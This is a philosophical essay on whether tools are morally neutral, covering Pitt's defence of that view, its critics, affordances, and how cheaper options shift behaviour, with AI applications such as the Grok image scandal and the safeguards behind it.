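# The argument that tools are neutral, and how it has fared in disputes over AI

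## The argument and the four claims inside it

The neutrality argument is that a tool is neither good nor bad, so blame and regulation should apply to its uses. The usual example is a knife. Miller writes in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?* that one person can use it to murder an innocent and another to peel an orange for someone who is starving. On the neutral view, the knife is a mere instrument in both cases and is not itself open to moral judgment. The best-known version of the argument is the American gun lobby's slogan, "guns don't kill people, people kill people". Joseph Pitt adapted it for the title of the fullest philosophical defence of the view, *"Guns Don't Kill, People Kill"; Values in and/or Around Technologies* (2014).

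Taken literally, the slogan is hard to deny. An essay in New Global Politics calls it a tautology, because guns do not aim and fire themselves, and people have always killed one another, with or without guns. But those who repeat it usually also mean to make a point about blame or law, which the slogan doesn't mention. The same essay describes it as a shield for the gun industry, and notes that the National Rifle Association (NRA) has for decades proposed gun locks and tougher penalties for crime in place of gun control.

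### Four claims that can come apart

The value claim is that artifacts contain no moral values. On this view, the wrong in a stabbing lies in the attacker's aims and the victim's injury, not in the knife. The causal claim is that a tool serves people's aims without changing what they tend to do. Brey (2018), who rejects this idea, describes it as neutrality "with respect to consequences". The responsibility claim is that only users are responsible for the harm they do with a tool. The regulatory claim is that law should restrict harmful uses, not the tools themselves.

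People often slide from one claim to the next. The philosopher John Danaher, writing for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), describes the reasoning that if technology has no values, its inventors seem free of responsibility for its ill effects, and society should let them innovate and leave the consequences to users. *On the Neutrality and Values of Artifacts*, a paper that opposes the neutral view, finds the same step among its defenders, who argue that nobody should stop the making of new artefacts (objects made for a purpose) because their users are to blame. Each step needs a premise that the previous one does not supply.

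If a customer says he means to stab his brother tonight and the shopkeeper sells him a knife anyway, the shopkeeper is partly to blame because he knew. This is true even if the knife contains no values and changed nothing in the customer's plans. So the value and causal claims can both hold while the responsibility claim fails. Miller considers a defender of neutrality who argues similarly that engineers should refuse to build a death camp because they can expect others to use it for evil, whether or not the buildings themselves embody evil. Miller thinks this is a weaker reason than embodied evil would be, since it leaves the engineers weighing imaginable good uses against the bad ones. It is still a strong enough reason to blame engineers who build the camp.

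A maker can also be responsible for harm without having foreseen or wanted it. Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, points out that ignorance is sometimes culpable, especially when a product is new and many people will use it. In AI, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li denies that tools have values of their own but still holds their makers responsible. Afifi-Sabet (2026) uses Li's statement as the title of an article, *'Tools don't have independent values — their values are human values'*, and takes it to mean that an AI tool reflects the values of those who build and deploy it.

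The causal claim can fail on its own. Edge's *Technologies Have Biases* observes that guns are much more biased toward killing than pillows are, although people have smothered relatives with pillows. This comparison holds even if a gun contains no values, because a gun makes killing quick and possible at a distance. An essay from Santa Clara University accepts the slogan as literally true but adds that owning a gun, though it compels nobody, can affect a person's emotions and habits and "incline us to act in certain ways". The size of such an effect has to be measured for each tool and can't be determined by deciding whether the value claim is true.

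Whether the law should restrict a tool is a separate question. Even if a bomber alone deserves the blame for a bombing, a state may still license the sale of explosives, because punishing the bomber afterwards does not help the people killed. In that case the responsibility claim holds and the regulatory claim fails. The regulatory claim can also hold when a tool is not neutral in its effects. A carving knife makes stabbing easier than a spoon does, but it is sensible for the law to punish stabbing and allow carving knives, because a ban would burden every cook in order to hinder a few attackers.

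In *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026), Tanya Klowden and the mathematician Terence Tao write that in theory "technology is morally neutral", but they also call AI tools "not necessarily morally neutral" and say that technology worsens old moral dilemmas and creates new ones. They argue against strict regulation because AI is already in wide use, and they expect strict rules at this stage to shut down good uses, such as faster scientific research, more than wasteful or malicious ones. People could accept or reject this prediction about the effects of regulation whether or not they think AI is neutral.

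### Who relies on the argument, and why it appeals

Outside philosophy, people often treat the neutral view as obvious. Heyndels reports that Noam Chomsky compared technology to a hammer, which can build a house or crush a skull, and quotes the mathematician Hannah Fry on GPS, which "was invented to launch nuclear missiles and now helps deliver pizzas". Some engineers and students of engineering, business and computer science also hold the view. A milder form of it shapes advice to the public. *It's Not the AI* (Steffen, Lee and colleagues, 2025) offers ten commandments for the responsible use of AI and emphasizes how each person uses it at home and at work. But it also says that AI mirrors human values and biases, so it does not make the value claim.

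Others have more to gain from the neutrality argument. Miller writes that weapon companies and dealers evade responsibility by saying that they merely provide neutral tools. (In the United States, a federal law also protects gun makers from most lawsuits over their customers' crimes.) Miller also cites Albert Speer, Hitler's architect and armaments minister, who presented himself at Nuremberg as concerned only with technical matters. Speer later admitted exploiting technicians' devotion to their work, and wrote that the apparent moral neutrality of technology had left them without scruples. The science writer Philip Ball, in The New World's *The dangerous myth of 'neutral' technology*, says the argument also tempts researchers, because it lets them pursue problems they find "technically sweet" without having to bother about the ethics.

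A convenient argument may still be sound, and both sides can be accused of evasion. Pitt complains that people who deny neutrality can blame a machine for what they chose to do. The argument is also plainly right that general-purpose tools have many uses, some of them far from anything their makers planned, as GPS shows, and that users choose among those uses. A person who wounds someone with a knife could have put it down, and any account of blame that leaves out that person is a bad one.

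Makers cannot foresee everything. Franssen, van de Poel and colleagues (2026), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology*, describe a difficulty that David Collingridge identified in 1980. While a technology is young, society can still control it but cannot predict its effects. By the time the effects are visible, the technology is part of daily life, investors have a stake in it, and it has become hard to control. Individual engineers also work under managers and market pressure, and each contributes to one part of a long development process.

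These facts are not enough to establish the responsibility claim. A user who chose freely is to blame, but someone else may be too, just as a getaway driver shares the blame for a robbery even though the robber acted freely. Limited foresight excuses a maker for harms nobody could have expected, but not for harms that continue after complaints have started to arrive.

The view that technology is value-laden rather than neutral "seems the majority position" among philosophers of technology, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and it has a long history. Karl Marx wrote in 1847 that the hand-mill gives a society with the feudal lord and the steam-mill one with the industrial capitalist. Langdon Winner argued in 1980 that artefacts "have politics", and that nuclear energy, for instance, seems to require an authoritarian style of management. Bruno Latour treated human and technological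 agency as symmetrical. Peter-Paul Verbeek dropped the full symmetry but kept the idea that technology alters human action. In Simon Fraser University's *On Guns and other Devices*, the philosopher Andrew Feenberg discusses Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, whose government collected guns and took control of gun makers. Feenberg tentatively suggests that samurai rule rested on a lifetime's training with the sword and could not survive a weapon that let any untrained person kill a samurai. If that is right, the shoguns understood that guns would change their society regardless of who held them or why.

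The tradition continues in the debate over AI. *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons* (2026) draws on the historian Melvin Kranzberg's first law, that technology "is neither good nor bad; nor is it neutral". It argues that calling AI good or bad is a category error, but that how people choose, or are coerced, to develop and use it is not neutral. Pope Leo XIV's 2026 encyclical, as extracted in The Tablet's *'The human person risks being reduced to a cog in a machine'*, similarly says that technology is not inherently evil but is "never neutral" in practice, because it takes on the character of the people who devise, finance, regulate and use it. Critics of neutrality also conflate claims, however. Franssen and colleagues warn that talk of technologies as moral agents tends to blur three ideas: that technologies carry values, that they shape what people do, and that they are themselves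 agents. Someone can accept the second idea without accepting the third.

### Two other meanings of "neutral"

Lawyers use "technological neutrality" for a principle of drafting. *Whole-Person Education for AI Engineers* (2025) defines it to mean that regulation should not impose different rules according to the technical means of providing a service. A fraud law that applies alike to letters, phone calls and chatbots is neutral in this sense. This principle is easily confused with the regulatory claim, and *Whole-Person Education for AI Engineers* discusses both under one heading, but a law can follow one without the other. For example, a ban on every device for secretly intercepting calls restricts tools without naming a particular technology, while a law against using drones to stalk people restricts only a use, even though it names a technology.

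People also call an AI system neutral when its answers take no side. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) studies whether AI systems play down their own makers' controversies. It uses "neutral" for technology that does not push its manufacturer's goals at the user's expense and, in particular, gives unbiased information. It cites xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which has presented its chatbot Grok as "politically neutral". A system may have or lack this kind of neutrality, and its makers have to work for it. A chatbot could be even-handed about elections and still make some other harm much easier to commit.

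### AI models and the people around them

The neutrality argument appeared in nearly its purest form in January 2026, in a dispute over xAI's chatbot Grok. Users of X, the social network xAI also runs, had found that Grok would edit photographs of real women on request to show them in bikinis or transparent clothes, and would post the results publicly. Chan (2026) reports in *Elon Musk's Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images* that the nonprofit AI Forensics examined 20,000 of Grok's images from one week and found that 2% showed a person who appeared to be 18 or younger. On 3 January an X user called DogeDesigner compared the complaints to blaming a pen for bad writing: "A pen doesn't decide what gets written. The person holding it does" (reproduced in BestMediaInfo, 2026). Musk replied that anyone using Grok to make illegal content would suffer the same consequences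 as if they had uploaded it.

Musk said that users are liable, which is compatible with xAI being liable too. Salvaggio (2026), in *Why Musk is Culpable in Grok's Undressing Disaster*, took him to be making the stronger claim that Grok is a neutral tool and all responsibility falls on its users. Salvaggio responded by describing how such a product works.

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends mostly on its weights, a collection of numbers, often many billions of them. During training, an automatic procedure runs the model on large amounts of text or images and gradually adjusts the weights until the output is close to what the developers want. When someone types a request, called a prompt, the model computes its answer from the prompt and the weights. The weights are an ordinary computer file, which a company can publish or keep on its own machines while selling access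 to the model.

Unlike a pen, an AI model can have safeguards, which are measures people take to stop it from producing harmful output. Some shape the model's weights through training. OpenAI removed pornographic pictures from the training data of its image generator DALL-E, and developers commonly train chatbots to refuse certain requests. Other safeguards work outside the weights. One is the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the company adds to every user's request. In Grok's system prompt, xAI wrote that the words "teenage" and "girl" do not necessarily imply that a person is underage, which Salvaggio thinks may have weakened the prompt's other instructions about children. Some companies also rewrite a user's prompt before the model receives it, or run a second program that inspects each image before anyone can see it. Grok had such image recognition, but xAI used it to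 put a warning over explicit pictures when it could have blocked them.

X suspended some users and then limited image generation to paying customers. *Grok, 'Censorship,' & the Collapse of Accountability* (DiResta and Szóka, 2026) reports that Grok's operators added safeguards against sexualized images about two weeks into the scandal, under pressure from foreign regulators and the public. Some users reported that they could still get such images. Even so, the earlier surge counts against the causal claim in this case. Software for undressing people in photographs already existed, and researchers had expected the practice to stay in obscure corners of the internet, but it spread when a popular product let people do it with one short public request.

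The developer builds the AI system, the deployer puts it into service, and the user gives it tasks. xAI was both developer and deployer of Grok, but the roles are often split. For example, one company trains a model, a bank builds a customer-service chatbot on it, and a customer types the questions. The bank writes the system prompt and chooses the filters, and the customer normally sees neither. This makes the responsibility claim harder to apply than it was with the knife, because the bank is also a user of the developer's model. If the developer says that only users are to blame, it may mean the bank, whereas the bank would mean the customer.

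## Whether an object can carry values

Joseph Pitt, a philosopher at Virginia Tech, accepts that people build things for good and bad reasons. But in his 2014 paper on the slogan "Guns don't kill, people kill," he denies that those reasons become part of what they build.

### Pitt's argument

Pitt begins with a definition. A value is "an endorsement of a preferred state of affairs" by a person or group, and it motivates them to act. People who value safety prefer a world with fewer accidents, and this moves them to put up handrails. Miller sets out the argument that follows in three steps:

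1. Artefacts embody values in more than a trivial sense only if people can identify those values empirically from the artefacts.
2. People cannot identify values empirically from artefacts.
3. Therefore artefacts embody no values at all, or embody them only in a trivial sense.

Pitt supports the second step mainly with a challenge. The political theorist Langdon Winner had argued that the New York planner Robert Moses built racism into the low bridges of Long Island. Pitt imagines a blueprint of one of these bridges and says, "Please point to the place where we see the value." If someone points to the arrow that marks the bridge's height above the road, Pitt replies that this is a distance, and asks why it should be a human value when other distances on the sheet, such as the depth of the roadbed, are not. He sees bricks, stones and pavement in the finished bridge, and asks of the values,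 "do they have colors? How much do they weigh?"

Pitt also considers a defense of the idea that objects carry values, based on the philosopher G. E. Moore's view that goodness is a real property that cannot be reduced to natural properties such as weight or shape. Pitt answers that if the values in bridges were like that, nobody could say where in the bridge they were, and talk about them would only be a metaphor.

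The words "trivial sense" in the conclusion come from a different argument. Miller illustrates it with engineers who must choose between a proven way of casting concrete ceilings and a much cheaper new one. How much evidence of safety they require depends on how they rank safety against cost, and the ceiling they cast reflects that ranking. Pitt agrees, but says that every human decision involves values in this way, so calling the ceiling value-laden reveals nothing special about ceilings. He adds that any artefact results from so many decisions that it would be arbitrary to pick out one value as *the* value in it. His university's football stadium, for example, brings the president prestige and gives players a step towards a career, while others may think it has no place in a university.

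Pitt says that he does not want to win by stipulating that artefacts cannot have values. *On the Neutrality and Values of Artifacts* replies that his definition of value does exactly this, because it requires endorsement and motivation, which only a creature with a mind can have. Heyndels traces the mistake to a confusion between valuing and what people value. Fairness is a value, and endorsing fairness is a way of valuing it. Someone can therefore see the value of safety in a handrail without thinking that the handrail endorses safety. Miller suggests defining a value as anything that serves as a basis for ranking some states of affairs above others. On this definition, someone can value the beauty of mathematics without any urge to do mathematics, and whether an artefact can embody a value remains an open question.

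### Values that nobody notices

Miller objects that the first premise confuses whether a value is present with whether anyone can recognize it. Pitt is a pragmatist, and pragmatists think a distinction is empty if it makes no difference to anyone's life. He seems to assume that a value can make such a difference only if people can recognize it. Miller thinks values in technology often work because people don't recognize them. High bars between the seats of a city bench stop homeless people from lying down, and most passers-by never think about the bars. If Winner is right about Moses, the low bridges avoided the opposition that a political decision to keep black New Yorkers off the beaches would probably have met. Miller also imagines a blind woman who admires great archers and collects their memorabilia. She could not recognize a good archer, but the archer's excellence would still be present.

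According to Heyndels, none of this counts against the premise, which requires only that someone can identify the value. The blind enthusiast might judge an archer by the way she talks or by feeling how steadily she draws the bow. Even if this enthusiast could not, other people could. Similarly, a person who cannot program will not learn from Twitter's code whether it boosts its owner's posts, but a programmer may. A counterexample would be an artefact containing a value that nobody could ever identify, and Miller does not give one.

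Heyndels is right about this. Miller even says that designers and historians can discover values that passers-by miss. The missing counterexample would be hard to find in real life, because anyone who named the artefact's value would have identified it.

But this defence of the first premise makes the second harder to defend. Heyndels reads "identifiable" generously, so that a value counts if some trained person can find it, perhaps with the help of documents. Pitt's challenge about the blueprint sets a much stricter standard, on which the value must be visible on the page or measurable in the bricks. By the strict standard the second premise is true, but the first is implausible, because a banknote is worth five dollars even though no measurement of its paper and ink would establish that. By the generous standard the first premise is reasonable, but Pitt's questions about colour and weight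 do not support the second. He needs a single standard on which both are true. *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?* (2024) similarly objects that Pitt refutes a literal view, on which values are physically attached to things, that his critics do not hold. It argues that the critics have to show instead that a design gives good reason to expect effects in line with a value, a test that can also be applied to a trained AI model.

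### Dikes, furnaces and broken hammers

The standard example against the second premise is a sea dike. Kroes and van de Poel (2014), in *Can technology embody values?*, compare it with a knife. A knife's function is to cut, which is separate from the good or harm that someone does by cutting. A sea dike's function is protection from flooding, which, in a passage that Miller quotes, they say "can hardly be distinguished from the final value" of safety. They use "final value" to mean something that people want for its own sake.

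They think the value of safety is extrinsic to the dike, meaning that it depends on things outside the dike, such as the people who live behind it and a standard by which drowning is bad. Miller makes the same point with a gun floating in outer space, which has no value of any kind because there is nobody to shoot and nobody to judge. But for an object to embody a value, the value must also depend on the object's own physical properties. A rare stamp does not embody value in this sense, because its value comes from its rarity, which is not a physical property.

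Kroes and van de Poel set two conditions for an artefact to carry a value. The properties its designers gave it must be able to bring about the value in suitable circumstances, and the designers must have made it to serve that value. A dike that would collapse in the first storm fails the first condition, however much its engineers cared about the village behind it. A sandbank that happens to shelter a village fails the second, because nobody made it for that purpose.

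Miller proposes a test that a historian could apply to a finished object. An artefact embodies a value if its function is value-laden, it needs certain physical features to perform that function effectively, and those features have no other reasonable justification. The clearest case comes from the philosopher Eric Katz's study of the furnaces in Nazi death camps. These furnaces had more chambers than those in ordinary crematoria, which sped up the burning. They had no ornament, and they did not keep the ashes of different people apart, because no family would come to bury them. An ordinary crematorium has no use for a furnace that mixes ashes, so the construction of these furnaces is evidence of their purpose, even without a written order.

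Most cases are less clear, usually because of the third condition. Bars on a bench keep people from lying down, but they can also help a frail person stand up. If that is a reasonable justification, Miller's test does not settle the case, and someone would have to find out why the city chose the bench. The test is also only a sufficient condition, so an artefact that fails it may still embody a value. Shrader-Frechette (2000), in *Reductionist Philosophy of Technology*, a review of an earlier book by Pitt, had used a stricter criterion. If people design a technology for a purpose such as indiscriminate killing, and nobody can use it in a way that thwarts that purpose, it cannot be neutral. Some biological weapons may meet this condition. Very few other things do, since people can usually find a harmless use for an object, such as using it for scrap.

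Heyndels agrees that the second premise is false but thinks some of Miller's arguments against it are too weak. Miller points out, for example, that people can see the value of safety in a "danger" sign, and that designers sometimes write their values into their plans. A defender of neutrality can answer that the message expresses a value but the sheet of metal, which could have any message painted on it, does not. Heyndels therefore attacks that answer's assumption that an artefact is only a physical object.

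A physical description of a hammer can include its mass, its shape and the gap between its loose head and its handle, but not the fact that it is broken. A hammer is broken only in relation to what it is for, which depends on what people intended. Engineers describe their products by function all the time. So anyone who calls the structure on Long Island a bridge, rather than a mass of stone in a certain position, is already describing more than its physical properties.

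Heyndels then argues that people can discover functions by ordinary research. Biologists found that hearts pump blood. Historians use letters and plans to work out what a builder wanted, and anthropologists may find that a totem pole strengthens a tribe's sense of identity even though no member of the tribe intended this. Heyndels concludes that if evidence shows that people designed an artefact for a bad purpose and mostly use it for that purpose, the same evidence shows that the artefact embodies a bad value.

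That last step is the weakest in the argument. Research can show that a bench keeps homeless people from sleeping on it, but not that this is wrong. A city councillor might accept every fact about the bench and call it a contribution to public order. Pitt could say that the wrongness, at least, cannot be observed. However, his critics only have to show that the bench serves a ranking of states of affairs in which an empty bench is better than one with somebody asleep on it. People can establish that fact without sharing the ranking, just as an atheist can see that a cross in a church carries a religious value.

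### The bridges of Long Island

In 1980, Winner described how Robert Moses, who ran much of New York's public building for decades, had put unusually low overpasses across the parkways to the Long Island beaches. Cars could pass under them but buses could not, so poor and black New Yorkers, who depended on buses, could not reach the beaches by those roads. Winner argued that Moses had intended this. He took his evidence from Robert Caro's biography of Moses, and also quoted the planner Lee Koppelman, who said Moses had made sure that "buses would never be able to use his goddamned parkways".

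Winner's claim was about particular bridges and doesn't imply that overpasses in general are racist. He distinguished technologies that are value-laden as a type from those in which only certain examples are.

The story became a standard example before historians and sociologists challenged it. In 1999 Bernward Joerges disputed the evidence Winner had taken from Caro, and in the same journal that year Steve Woolgar and Geoff Cooper placed the bridges among the "urban legends" of their field. Parkways of the period were meant for private cars and generally had rules against buses and trucks. This matters for Miller's third condition because, if a rule already kept buses off the road, a low bridge has an ordinary justification, which is that it is cheaper to build than a high one. Moses may still have been a racist and may have welcomed the effect, but the height of the bridges is then poor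 evidence of his purpose.

Pitt mentions the historians' dispute but sets it aside, because he thinks that even if Moses did plan to keep black people off the beaches, the racism was in Moses and not in the bridge. Miller, who takes the other side, treats the story as true for the sake of argument.

Pitt writes that technologies "cannot in any legitimate sense embody values". Heyndels takes this to mean that no artefact could possibly embody a moral value. A single possible exception, even one that has never existed, would make that claim false. The story about Moses's bridges can therefore be used against Pitt even though it is doubtful. If a planner could build low bridges to keep out black visitors, and those bridges would embody racism, then Pitt's claim is false whatever Moses did.

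However, an imagined case can settle the dispute only if both sides agree on how to describe it, and Pitt would describe the imagined bridges as he does the real ones, as stone that a racist had arranged. The example therefore needs the support of Heyndels's argument about function. A possible exception is enough to refute the philosophical claim that objects cannot carry values, but an accusation against the actual bridges or their builder needs historical evidence.

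### Strong and weak neutrality

Heyndels calls the claim that artefacts are necessarily neutral the strong version of the neutrality thesis. Someone can reject it without believing that every artefact carries values. They might think that benches with bars do but spoons do not, and most critics of Pitt hold a view like this.

Several weaker theses could therefore still be true even though the strong one fails. The most modest, that many artefacts embody no moral values, is very plausible, and Kroes and van de Poel accept that a knife embodies none. Another is that artefacts do embody values, but always conflicting ones that cancel each other out. Heyndels doubts that anyone can make sense of adding values up in this way, or show that the sum is always zero. When a dike protects a town but destroys a salt marsh, the town's safety does not restore the marsh.

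Pitt's own weaker thesis is that artefacts may embody values, but so many that saying so tells us nothing significant. Critics often pass over it, although *On the Neutrality and Values of Artifacts* quotes Pitt as saying that he has been defending this version more seriously. Showing that one bench embodies one value refutes the strong version but not the weaker one.

*On the Neutrality and Values of Artifacts* answers the objection that it is arbitrary to attribute some values to an artefact and not others. It separates the artefact's function from the motives of the people who make or use it. A bricklayer may work on a prison for the wages, and someone may throw a chair in a fight, but paying wages and hitting people are not the functions of a prison or a chair. The distinction works well for one of Pitt's examples, the F-16 fighter jet, which he says people can value for its manoeuvring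 or design as well as for its use in war. Governments buy F-16s because they are weapons, and the admiration is incidental. The distinction works less well for his stadium, because its function is to let crowds watch games, and no particular moral value follows from that. Miller replies that a university that did not care about football would have built a dozen dingy bleachers, but this shows only that the university valued football, which Pitt never denied.

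Miller also answers the charge of triviality by arguing that values in technology last. A decision can be reversed, but New York's subway still has many staircases and few lifts, and making all of it accessible would mean digging up much of the system and moving water and power lines. In 2016, computers from the 1970s that ran on eight-inch floppy disks still controlled the American nuclear arsenal. Such choices can continue to have effects after the people who made them have died, even if their successors disagree with them.

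That is true and important, but Pitt can accept it. He can say that a staircase excludes people in wheelchairs for a century because of its shape, and that this is a lasting consequence of a decision, not a value in the staircase. The subway is better evidence against the causal claim, that tools don't change what people do, than against the value claim.

### What Pitt can still say

Suppose two cities install identical benches with bars, one city to keep homeless people from sleeping on them and the other to help old people stand up. If one bench embodies hostility and the other kindness, the difference lies in the history of the two cities, not in the benches themselves. Pitt made the general point in *Ethical Colonialism* (2004), ten years before his main paper. He wrote that the use of artefacts "exhibits the normativity of the users, not the things", and that whatever is normative in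 designing or making them lies in the values behind people's decisions.

The example supports Pitt, but it proves less than it seems to. A perfect forgery of a five-dollar bill is physically identical to a real one, but it is still a forgery because the government did not issue it. People are not confused when they call the *bill* counterfeit, even though what makes it so happened somewhere else. By the same reasoning, the hostile bench would be hostile because of its origin. Miller similarly uses money to show that an objective fact about a piece of paper can depend on people's beliefs.

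Pitt could accept even this and say that "the bench is hostile" is a short way of saying who ordered it and why. The two sides would then agree about the benches and the cities, and much of their remaining disagreement would be about wording. Miller denies that the dispute is only verbal, because evil embodied in a death camp would be a stronger reason not to build it than its likely uses are. The same reasoning would apply to the furnaces in a science-fiction series Miller cites, where people stop dying and officials plan to burn those whose lives they think are no longer worth living. But someone who thinks that values exist only in people can also refuse absolutely to build the furnaces, on the ground that nobody may build a thing whose function is to burn living people. That prohibition can apply to the act of building whether or not the furnace itself carries a value.

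The critics also disagree about what happens when an artefact's use changes. For Kroes and van de Poel, the value it embodies depends on the purpose and potential that its designers gave it. They distinguish this embodied value from the value that designers intend and the value that people realize in use. The distinction helps answer one of Pitt's objections, that bus makers might have responded to Moses's bridges by selling lower buses, which would have carried black passengers to the beach. In their view, the bridges would still have embodied exclusion, but it would no longer have been realized. Heyndels also counts the purposes of later users. If designers made something for a bad purpose and most people then use it for a good one, it may come to embody a different value. Alfred Nobel, by most accounts, did not intend dynamite for killing people, but killing became one of the reasons that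 people went on making it.

Counting users' purposes makes the theory more flexible and brings it closer to Pitt's position. If enough good use can change the value in an object without changing the object, then users supply at least part of that value. What remains of Auschwitz has been a memorial since 1947, far longer than it was a camp, but it would be strange to conclude that its furnaces now embody remembrance. They can serve remembrance because their construction still shows what they were for. Here the designers' purpose seems to matter more than a count of uses. Tollon (2021), in *Artifacts and affordances*, rejects neutrality but finds several shortcomings in accounts based on designed properties, and looks instead at the actions objects make possible.

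Cases without bad intentions are harder for everyone. In 2009 two people showed in a widely watched video that a Hewlett-Packard camera followed a white woman's face but not a black man's. Earlier, colour film had captured light skin well and dark skin poorly, and photo laboratories had calibrated their colours against a picture of a white woman. Miller admits the three-part test does not cover these products, but thinks they may reveal what their makers tacitly assumed about who the customers were. Heyndels says the products go against fairness because they contribute to inequality, whatever anyone intended.

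In 2023, Pitt attributed bias in facial recognition software to the programmers, who had trained it with biased instructions and data. *On the Neutrality and Values of Artifacts* objects that the programmers may have had no bias, and that software can treat people unfairly even so. Pitt may then have no biased person to point to. He could still reply that the software has a harmful fault, and that a harmful fault is not a value. This seems the better description of a camera that fails by accident. That description no longer fits once the maker learns of the fault and keeps selling the camera, because the fault then reflects a decision about whose faces are worth the cost of a repair.

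The value claim therefore holds for many artefacts but not all. A kitchen knife can reasonably count as neutral, because its function is separate from the good or harm people do with it. A death-camp furnace cannot, unless "value" means something only a mind could have. Calling anything in between "just a tool" is a factual claim about what its makers designed it to do and why they gave it its features, and evidence from its design and history can disprove that claim.

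## How design makes some uses more likely

A kitchen knife may contain no values and still affect how a quarrel ends. So the causal claim, that a tool serves people's aims without changing what they tend to do, must be tested separately. Bruno Latour found this claim in the gun lobby's slogan. In a passage that Tollon quotes, Latour says that for the NRA a gun merely speeds up the killing, and "at no point does the gun modify one's goal". On this view, someone without a gun would do the same thing with fists or a knife, only more slowly.

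The claim could be false in two ways. A tool might change what people want, or it might only change which of their wants they act on. The evidence that tools change wants is partly personal testimony, which conflicts. Miller, who carried an M-16 rifle for about three years in a non-combat military role, says it felt like "a heavy broomstick". Miller contrasts this with the memoir of Geoffrey Canada, who carried a gun as a teenager in the South Bronx. Canada felt like a superhero, and knew he would eventually pull the trigger if he kept carrying the gun. Both are probably telling the truth, and the effect may depend on who carries the gun and where. It is easier to show that tools change what people do while their wants stay the same.

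### What a thing lets people do

An affordance is an action that an artefact makes possible or easy for a given user in a given setting. The psychologist James Gibson coined the word for what an environment offers an animal, and designers later adopted it. The philosopher Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, stresses that an affordance depends on both the object and the user. A chair affords sitting because it is stable and the right shape, and because of how human bodies bend and what people have learned to do with chairs. Tollon adds that a desk an adult can write on may be a shelter for an animal.

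Klenk bases an account of values on this idea. As Tollon describes it, an artefact can embody a value by enabling valuable actions, whether or not anyone performs them. By the same reasoning, a rifle that makes killing easy embodies something bad even while locked in a cupboard. Klenk's account does not depend on the designers' intentions, which were essential for Kroes and van de Poel. This is practical because intentions are often undocumented and the value of a thing can change when people find a new use for it. It also means that when the two cities install identical benches with bars for opposite reasons, the benches embody the same values if they allow and prevent the same actions for the same kinds of people.

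Klenk's recent work applies the idea to generative AI. It opens with a woman in a café confiding in an old friend, a patient listener who turns out to be a chatbot. Klenk argues that generative AI leads people to treat its output as if a person had written it, even when they don't believe the system understands anything. People are used to reading coherent, responsive language as the expression of somebody's thoughts. Designers strengthen this tendency when they add a conversational interface, a voice or an apparent memory. If Klenk is right, a company that gives its chatbot a warm voice makes lonely people more likely to confide in it, whatever the company intended.

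The main difficulty for the account is that almost any object can be used for almost anything. A spoon can be used to kill, so if the mere possibility of an action were enough, a spoon and an assault rifle would embody the same evil. Klenk therefore asks what ordinary users can do in ordinary circumstances, which helps, although people may disagree about what is ordinary. Tollon thinks the account is still insufficient, because affordances differ in force and in what they mean to different people. Everyone in a room may be able to drink a glass of water, but it attracts only those who are thirsty. Tollon proposes grading affordances by how strongly they draw people to act, and suggests that an AK-47 draws people to lethal force more strongly than a small handgun does.

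If affordances come in degrees, people can ask how much more killing there is when people have rifles, instead of whether a rifle affords killing. They can investigate this without agreeing on whether a rifle embodies values.

### When the worse option gets cheaper

Morrow (2013), in *When Technologies Makes Good People Do Bad Things*, uses elementary economics to explain how such changes come about. An invention reduces the money, time, trouble or emotional strain it takes to reach some goal. Morrow imagines a lover of musicals who lives three hours from New York. A Broadway show takes her nine hours, including the journey, and a show at the local community theatre takes three, so she goes to the local one. Then a fast train cuts the journey to an hour each way. Broadway now takes five hours, and she starts going there. The train changed her choice by making the Broadway trip shorter, without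 forcing her to do anything or altering her taste in musicals.

The same reasoning applies to worse behaviour. One of Morrow's examples is that the internet has made it emotionally easier to say hurtful things to strangers. A tool can also change the incentives of people who never use it. When large farms adopted a mechanical tomato harvester, the price of tomatoes fell. Small farmers who still picked by hand had to pick more to earn the same amount, and many stopped growing tomatoes.

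Morrow argues against a broader thesis than the causal claim, one that also makes a claim about blame. It holds that an invention can do more harm than good only if its users have "vicious" preferences, meaning ones for which they deserve condemnation, or act in ignorance. To refute it, Morrow needs cases in which decent people who know what they are doing produce a bad result.

Industrial fishing equipment makes overfishing more likely. With traditional methods it is hard to empty a large fishery, so nobody has to hold back. Industrial equipment makes it easy, and each crew gains by catching more. If the other crews are already taking too much, a crew that limits its own catch loses income without saving the fishery. So every crew goes on fishing, the stock collapses, and all end up poorer than before. Television also makes some choices more likely, because it offers immediate pleasure every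 evening, while learning an instrument is frustrating at first and pays off years later. People tend to give too little weight to distant rewards, so many watch television and are worse off in the long run by their own standards.

A defender of neutrality can reply that these people are not so innocent, because the crews are selfish and the viewers lack self-control. Morrow answers that morality does not require sacrifices that achieve almost nothing, and that impatience is a weakness but not a wrong. He adds that even if these are vices, nearly everyone has them. Blaming such common vices for a technology's effects would be like blaming the harm from a toxic insecticide on people's susceptibility to poison.

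In his essay for IEET, John Danaher raises a better objection. A fisherman who knows that the stock is collapsing, and why, seems to deserve some blame if he keeps overfishing. Danaher would also accept some blame for spending a whole afternoon streaming a series, though not for an occasional lapse. This weakens Morrow's conclusion about blame, because whether a preference is decent or culpable depends partly on what a person knows. But the causal claim still fails, because the same fishermen, with the same characters, could not have emptied the sea with the old equipment.

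Danaher also points out that technology can encourage good behaviour. Cheap monitoring, for example, makes it easier to enforce a fishing quota. Design can also change behaviour without saving people much effort or money. Tollon cites British workplace pensions, which began to enrol workers automatically unless they opted out. Participation among eligible private-sector workers rose by 37 percentage points, although joining had previously only meant filling in a form.

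### An invented example

Suppose a town has 10,000 people, each of whom would gain something from secretly reading a neighbour's private messages. Their gains are spread evenly on a scale from 0 to 100, with 100 people for each point. A person reads the messages if the gain exceeds the effort of getting at them, so if that effort is *e* on the same scale, 100 × (100 − *e*) people will read them.

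At first, reading the messages takes 99 units of effort, and 100 people do it. Then a company sells a tool that cuts the effort to 90, and 1,000 people do it. If the company adds a safeguard that raises the effort to 97, the number falls to 300. Nobody's aims change at any stage. The 900 people added by the tool already wanted to read the messages, but they would gain only between 90 and 99 units from doing so, which didn't justify the original effort.

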